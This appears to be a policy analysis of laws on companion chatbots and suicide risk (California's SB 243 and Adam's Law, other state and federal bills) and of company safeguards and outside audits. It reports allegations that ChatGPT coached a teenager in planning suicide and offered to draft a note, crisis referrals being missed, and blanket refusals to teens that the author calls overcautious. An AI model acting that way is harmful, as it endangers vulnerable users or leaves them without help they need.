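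SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) prohibits operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line or text service, and the operator must publish details of it on its website. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must also make clear that it is AI. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows are minors to take a break.

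McBain thinks the protocols and referrals are worthwhile but doubts that reminders will do much. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) gives some support to this doubt, warning that users may become apathetic and ignore repeated notices.

McBain's larger doubt is whether SB 243 covers ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini at all, since it doesn't list them as examples. The law doesn't list any products, but defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs," including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. ChatGPT can do this, whatever OpenAI built it for. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, but people plainly use ChatGPT for more than that.

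A California Legislature analysis of the bill supports McBain's position. It contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini" with companion platforms such as Replika, and a court might take that as a sign of what legislators intended. But the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads the definition as applying regardless of a chatbot's purpose. The California Broadband & Video Association complained that the definition was too broad, according to a later bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law is better read as covering general-purpose chatbots, although a company could use the text to argue otherwise.

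McBain also said that many parts of the rules aren't enforced until the middle of 2027. That is mostly wrong about SB 243. Only the requirement to send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention has a delayed start date, July 1, 2027. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, makes a similar mistake, giving July 2027 as the effective date of the entire law. Anyone injured by a violation can already sue for a court order and for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. This is fairly weak enforcement, though, because someone has to get hurt before they can sue.

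The reports will probably be less useful than those required by an earlier version of the bill, which would have made operators count how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. Under the final law, they count crisis referrals. A high count could mean that a chatbot is good at noticing people in danger, or only that it has many users, and it doesn't measure how many people the chatbot missed. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, but as Daily Journal notes, the law gives no guidance on which methods qualify. McBain's benchmarks could fill this gap.

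The earlier version also required regular outside audits and a public summary of the findings, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law requires neither. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support after legislators made changes that industry had requested, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS).

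### Adam's Law

Audits returned the following year in SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. The law is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents had sued OpenAI, and it keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. Its name suggests that it applies to ChatGPT, and Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies like OpenAI could face liability under it. OpenAI supported the bill.

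*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) applies to users under 18. It comes closer to McBain's demands than any earlier law, though nearly every provision falls somewhat short of them.

| McBain's demand | What Adam's Law requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks set by a scientific body | A risk assessment that cites the public benchmarks the company consulted | Each company chooses its own tests and need not publish the scores |
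| Regular outside audits | A first audit by January 2029 for existing chatbots, then one every two years | No minimum score |
| Penalties for companies that fail | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one | Penalties are for breaking the law's rules, not for poor test results |
| A person who steps in during a crisis | A notice to a linked parent or a direct route to a crisis line | No employee has to review the conversation |
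| Age checks and limits for minors | Age checks, or child protections for everyone; by default, one hour per session and two hours per day | Little |
| Clinical trials for products sold as mental-health care | No diagnosis or treatment of children unless the FDA regulates the product as a medical device | Adults |

The benchmark provision takes effect on July 1, 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children, summarize the results of its evaluations, and take reasonable steps to reduce any risk it finds. A company that relied only on public benchmarks must justify not doing other tests. This requirement is sensible because companies can train on public questions, but it also means two companies may test for different things and report results that nobody can compare. The public gets a general description of the company's safety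 measures. That description doesn't meet McBain's first demand, which was for results that parents can read and interpret.

The audits under Adam's Law also differ from the ones McBain wants, in which an outside body would run a standard set of tests on the models. Under the law, the auditor reports on whether the company has set up and followed policies that comply with it, and describes the testing behind the company's safeguards. An auditor might well notice a lapse like GPT-5.1's on McBain's riskiest questions, but the law doesn't make that an automatic failure.

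The schedule is slow for an industry that releases models every few months. A company must commission an extra audit before releasing a modified chatbot if its own assessment shows an increased risk to children, so the company decides whether it needs one. The full audit report is confidential, but the company must post a high-level summary, and the state attorney general can obtain a copy of the report for cause. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032.

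That exemption matters because other developers use these models in their own products, such as the video game in an example from McBain's colleagues. SB 243 exempts game characters only if they cannot discuss mental health or self-harm. A character that a child could tell about suicidal thoughts would therefore count as a companion chatbot, and whoever makes it available would have to provide a crisis protocol. If that is a small game studio, no auditor has to check the protocol before 2032.

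When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the law lets it choose between notifying a linked parent and connecting the child directly to a crisis line. This is more flexible than Lecher's news coverage suggests, which says operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A company must try to notify a parent if it learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Letting companies choose has some merit, since alerting a parent could endanger certain children, but it falls short of the human review McBain proposed. Families can sue over actual harm from a failed crisis protocol, but only public prosecutors can act against a company that skips its risk assessment or audit.

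The treatment rule probably addresses McBain's complaint about Illinois better than any other provision in these laws. It prohibits an unproven product from treating children until the FDA regulates it as a medical device, so legislators won't have to repeal the rule if chatbots turn out to work.

Adam's Law also appears to have a drafting problem. It deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminders, but most of the replacements do not start until July 1, 2027. Most California laws take effect on January 1 of the year after the governor signs them. Unless another bill fills the gap, children will have neither the old rules nor most of the new ones for the first half of 2027, though SB 243's crisis protocol will still cover users of all ages.

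### Other states and the federal government

Legislators in 34 states proposed about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July. Many of the proposals, including those in Colorado, Georgia and Washington, copy SB 243. The JCOTS report lists the provisions most of them share: notices that the chatbot isn't human, crisis protocols, a ban on posing as a licensed professional, annual reports, extra protection for minors, and enforcement by the state attorney general. It does not list benchmarks or outside audits. The report also warns that attorneys general are often short of resources, and that without a technical agency to write detailed rules, nobody can clarify the vaguer provisions.

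New York's 2025 law on AI companions requires operators to refer users at risk of suicide to appropriate care, with penalties of up to $15,000 per day. A separate state bill, still pending when Aldhalimi wrote, would copy the Illinois approach and raise the maximum fine to $50,000 per violation.

Federal policy helps explain why so many of these laws focus on children. In December 2025 an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but it exempted child-safety protections. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override most state regulation of AI while supporting active regulation to protect children, according to National Law Review. This gives states a good reason to limit their laws to minors, but in McBain's surveys, people aged 18 to 21 were the most likely to ask chatbots for mental-health advice.

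By mid-August 2026 Congress had not enacted any of the chatbot bills before it. The KIDS Act had gone furthest, having passed the House. It would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources and a break reminder after three hours. The GUARD Act would bar minors from using AI companions. The SAFE BOTs Act includes a four-year federal study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, which could provide the kind of evidence McBain says is missing. But it would stop states from passing laws on the same matters, and it has no equivalent to California's audits. A weak federal law that overrides state laws could therefore leave McBain further from his goal than no federal law.

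The FDA could require proper trials, but its authority depends largely on what a company says its product is for. The research institute Data & Society argues in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that many developers deliberately call their chatbots wellness or companionship tools to avoid medical-device rules. It found that language models regularly function as mental-health tools whatever their label. Some developers want the FDA to keep distinguishing wellness tools from products that make clinical claims.

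McBain's proposal has the same weakness. He would ask for device-style trials only from companies that advertise a mental-health benefit, so a company could avoid the trials by rewriting its advertisements. His proposal would then rely on benchmarks and audits to catch those products, but outside California's rules for children, no state or federal law described here requires benchmarks or audits.

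## Company safeguards and the case for outside audits

With so few legal requirements, users depend mostly on safeguards that companies adopt by choice. The companies have a reasonable case for keeping safeguards voluntary. They can consult clinicians, train a model on crisis conversations, publish the results, and change a product with hundreds of millions of users within weeks, while Adam's Law doesn't require a first audit of existing chatbots until January 2029.

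Some people outside the companies also distrust quick legislation. The technology-policy think tank ITIF accepts in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that child suicides and other recent tragedies show a need for effective rules. But it warns lawmakers against rushing and objects to proposals that rely on age verification and vague definitions of harm.

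### What the companies have done

Many of the current safeguards followed the lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. The parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son in planning his suicide and offered to draft a note (AP, 2025). OpenAI has disputed the claims in the lawsuits families have brought against it, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). The company has acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. In *Helping people when they need it most*, it also acknowledged that its classifier sometimes underestimates how severe a message is, so content that should have been blocked gets through.

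A week after the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that parents would be able to link their accounts to a teenager's, turn off certain features, and receive an alert if ChatGPT detected acute distress. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 120-day plan that also included letting users name trusted contacts. OpenAI had begun sending some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which spend longer on each answer and, the company says, apply safety guidelines more consistently.

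Meta announced that same week that its chatbots would no longer discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers and would direct them to expert resources. This is safer than answering a dangerous question, but it resembles the blanket caution McBain criticized in Gemini, because a teenager who wants to talk about a bad night gets little more than a referral.

Anthropic told AP that it would review McBain's 30-question study, and Google did not respond. McBain says in RAND's March 2026 podcast that the platforms he shared findings with seemed responsive and eager to improve. By November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that rates technology for families, had found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide. It still judged all four unsafe for the wider range of mental health conditions that teenagers have.

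OpenAI quantified its own progress in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies and giving general advice. The company then compared an updated GPT-5 with earlier models in three areas.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
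| Estimated fall in substandard replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Score on OpenAI's automated test, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Same test, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

(The psychosis column's reply figures cover severe mental health symptoms more broadly.)

These are large improvements for about two months' work, and no legislature could have produced them so quickly. But by OpenAI's own later standard, the model it released in August replied well in only 27% of the difficult conversations involving severe symptoms. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail them, so the failure rate in ordinary use would have been much lower.

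It is hard to say how much lower, because the reductions in real use are given without a baseline. A 65% fall could leave very few bad replies or a great many, depending on how many there were at the start. The clinicians' ratings are the most independent part of the evidence, but pairs of clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

### McBain's reply

McBain called the OpenAI and Meta measures encouraging but "incremental steps." He told AP that without independent benchmarks, clinical testing and enforceable standards, the public was still relying on companies to regulate themselves. His objection would hold even if every number in the table were right, because OpenAI decided what a good reply was, wrote the test, ran it, and chose when to publish.

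Later test results support McBain's position. The next version, GPT-5.1, did worse than GPT-5 on his riskiest questions when Stamatis's team tested it through the programming interface. A company can make a model worse within weeks, just as it can fix one, and a voluntary report on one version doesn't oblige it to report on the next.

McBain's complaints about HealthBench, OpenAI's general health benchmark, are now partly out of date. HealthBench uses about 5,000 conversations on all kinds of health problems. McBain pointed out that its emergency cases could be about choking as easily as suicide, and he was right that it's a poor guide to suicide risk. But when he said this in March 2026, OpenAI had already published the suicide-specific results above. He also said that OpenAI didn't report HealthBench scores for GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, although the company had included HealthBench results in its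 GPT-5 launch.

OpenAI has since released a mental-health benchmark and started reporting tests for under-18s in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. This addresses much of McBain's complaint about missing information, although all of these tests are still OpenAI's own. His complaint about readability still holds, since a parent can't easily tell whether 91% on a deliberately difficult test is reassuring.

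### ChatGPT for Teens

The most ambitious company safeguard so far is a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, which OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), which OpenAI published a month earlier, compares keeping teenagers off AI until adulthood to keeping an earlier generation off the internet. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity.

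According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in the teen version if they give an age under 18 or its software estimates that they are under 18. This version limits sensitive content, reminds teenagers to take breaks, and is not supposed to encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents with linked accounts can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. OpenAI also said it was extending parental alerts to cover eating disorders.

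This covers much of what McBain asks for under age checks and limits for minors. An outside group, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, tested whether it works by running more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The institute, which reported the tests in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

The alerts to parents did worst. The testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent, and played four characters who explicitly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. None of the conversations, which lasted from under five minutes to an hour, triggered an alert. Testers had used a separate account for weeks before the launch, and psychiatrists judged that 541 of its prompts called for crisis resources. The parent got two alerts, three hours and three days after the first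 serious disclosure. An account from after the launch also produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on those topics, but neither alert gave the time of the conversation.

The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is, which is plausible but not well established. OpenAI told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the new accounts hadn't been. The new accounts were also free, while those that produced alerts appear to have been paid. With four alerts in total, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of these differences mattered. It is still bad that some accounts linked for more than three hours produced no alerts. OpenAI also added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after seeing a draft of the assessment, so a parent who had just linked an account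 would have had no reason to expect a delay.

Two other results don't depend on the alerts. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to give more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the psychiatrists thought were needed. Test accounts registered to adults also never moved to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged the claim. Teenagers who lie about their age when signing up may therefore get none of these protections.

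The institute did not measure how consistently its testers scored replies, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. So the assessment is better evidence that some safeguards failed in September than that the teen version made ChatGPT worse.

### Human review of dangerous conversations

McBain's proposal for a human to step in would address one weakness of automated safeguards. Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor at Brown University who worked on the 30-question study, told AP that he has a responsibility to intervene if he thinks a patient is at high risk of suicide. Chatbots have no such duty, and he said they mostly put the responsibility back on the user by telling them to call a hotline.

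A limited form of human review already exists. When OpenAI introduced parental alerts in September 2025, it said a small team of trained people would review possible cases before notifying parents. McBain's version would go further because employees would review whatever a classifier flags, and he doesn't restrict that review to teenagers with linked accounts.

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when it screens for something rare. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million weekly users, and 0.15% of them are at risk. The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate of the share of users whose conversations in a given week include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also that the classifier detects 95% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

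- 1.2 million users are at risk, and the classifier catches 1.14 million of them.
- It misses the other 60,000.
- It wrongly flags about 8 million of the remaining 798.8 million users.
- Out of about 9.1 million flags, 1.14 million are correct, or about one in eight.

ChatGPT reportedly had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, which would raise all the counts by at least a quarter but leave the one-in-eight ratio unchanged. The 95% and 1% figures are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in its October 2025 report, saying it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. This also makes its 0.15% estimate uncertain, and the company warns that the figure may change materially.

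If each review took five minutes, 9.1 million flags a week would need about 19,000 employees reviewing conversations 40 hours a week. Cutting wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% would reduce this to about 4,000 employees, and about three flags in five would then be correct. So the proposal is workable only if the company can make wrong flags very rare, but a stricter classifier will usually miss more people in danger.

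A company could reduce the load by having a second model sort the flags and send only the most urgent ones to people. Smaller products can already respond quickly. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that when testers made similar disclosures to AI mental health apps for teenagers, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes. The institute accepts that a product of ChatGPT's size may need to work differently.

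Privacy problems are harder to solve by hiring more staff. In the example, employees would read the conversations of 8 million people a week who were not at risk, many of whom would presumably be discussing grief, illness or a friend's suicide. A company that finds someone in danger may still not know whom to call, because adults and teenagers who signed up alone have no linked parent.

Contacting a parent can also be dangerous. One of the institute's test characters, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. A trained reviewer could look for another adult or a crisis service, whereas an automatic alert might go straight to the father. This is probably the best argument for using human reviewers, and it applies even if software becomes much better at detecting risk.

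Users may also stop confiding in chatbots if they expect an employee to read what they write. McBain thinks anonymity is a large part of chatbots' appeal to young people, and most users in his team's November survey had told nobody that they used them for advice. Some users would move to a product with weaker safeguards, or say nothing to anyone. Nobody knows how many would do so, but a company could measure this by introducing human review gradually and checking whether disclosures fall. It would make sense to start with minors in immediate danger, tell users clearly when a person may read a conversation, and let adults name a trusted contact if they wish.

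### What an outside audit would add

The dispute over parental alerts shows the limits of testing a product from outside. The institute could see that no alert arrived, but not whether the classifier missed the conversation, a reviewer dismissed it, or the system was still waiting for the accounts to finish linking. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and an auditor with access to OpenAI's internal logs could have quickly determined which was correct.

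Auditors would need several kinds of access:

- **Test accounts** of different ages, both free and paid, some with months of ordinary history, on the consumer apps as well as the programming interfaces
- **Records of flags**, including when the classifier raised each one, what a reviewer decided, and when an alert went out
- **A sample of real conversations that the classifier did not flag**, without names, because missed cases can't be counted from flagged conversations alone
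- **New models before release**, with notice of later changes that could affect crisis replies

The third item raises a privacy problem, since removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous. Auditors could work on the company's computers, under confidentiality rules, and publish only totals. Those totals would fill gaps in OpenAI's published figures, including how many substandard replies remain after a 65% reduction. They would also let parents compare ChatGPT with Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on the same measures.

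Supporters of outside testing often compare it to product safety tests. In Tech Policy Press' *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, Common Sense Media promises to test chatbots as rigorously as others crash-test cars. But unlike a crash-tested car, which stays much the same, a chatbot can change overnight when its maker updates it. Audits would therefore have to include automated tests with every significant update and slower reviews by clinicians at longer intervals. The platform McBain's team is building could run the automated tests but not the clinician reviews.

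McBain has not said who should do the auditing. The Youth AI Safety Institute is an obvious candidate, but Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* lists Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its funders. The institute still gave ChatGPT its worst rating, though it let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors, which is sensible. But an auditor that can impose penalties shouldn't depend on voluntary donations from the companies it audits. A compulsory fee collected and distributed by a public agency would be safer.

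McBain hasn't set pass marks either. The institute requires 95% on the harms it considers most severe. That's reasonable for something testers can check easily, such as whether a reply to an explicit suicidal statement included a crisis line. The same mark would make little sense for the overall quality of a reply, since OpenAI's clinicians disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time. A regulator could set strict pass marks for the clear cases and publish the quality scores without penalties.

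McBain also has not said how large the penalties should be, but the amount matters less than his condition that they last until the company improves. A single fine could be trivial for a company with a billion users. A fine that grows each week, or a ban on serving minors until the company is retested, would give it a reason to improve as quickly as its defenders say it can.
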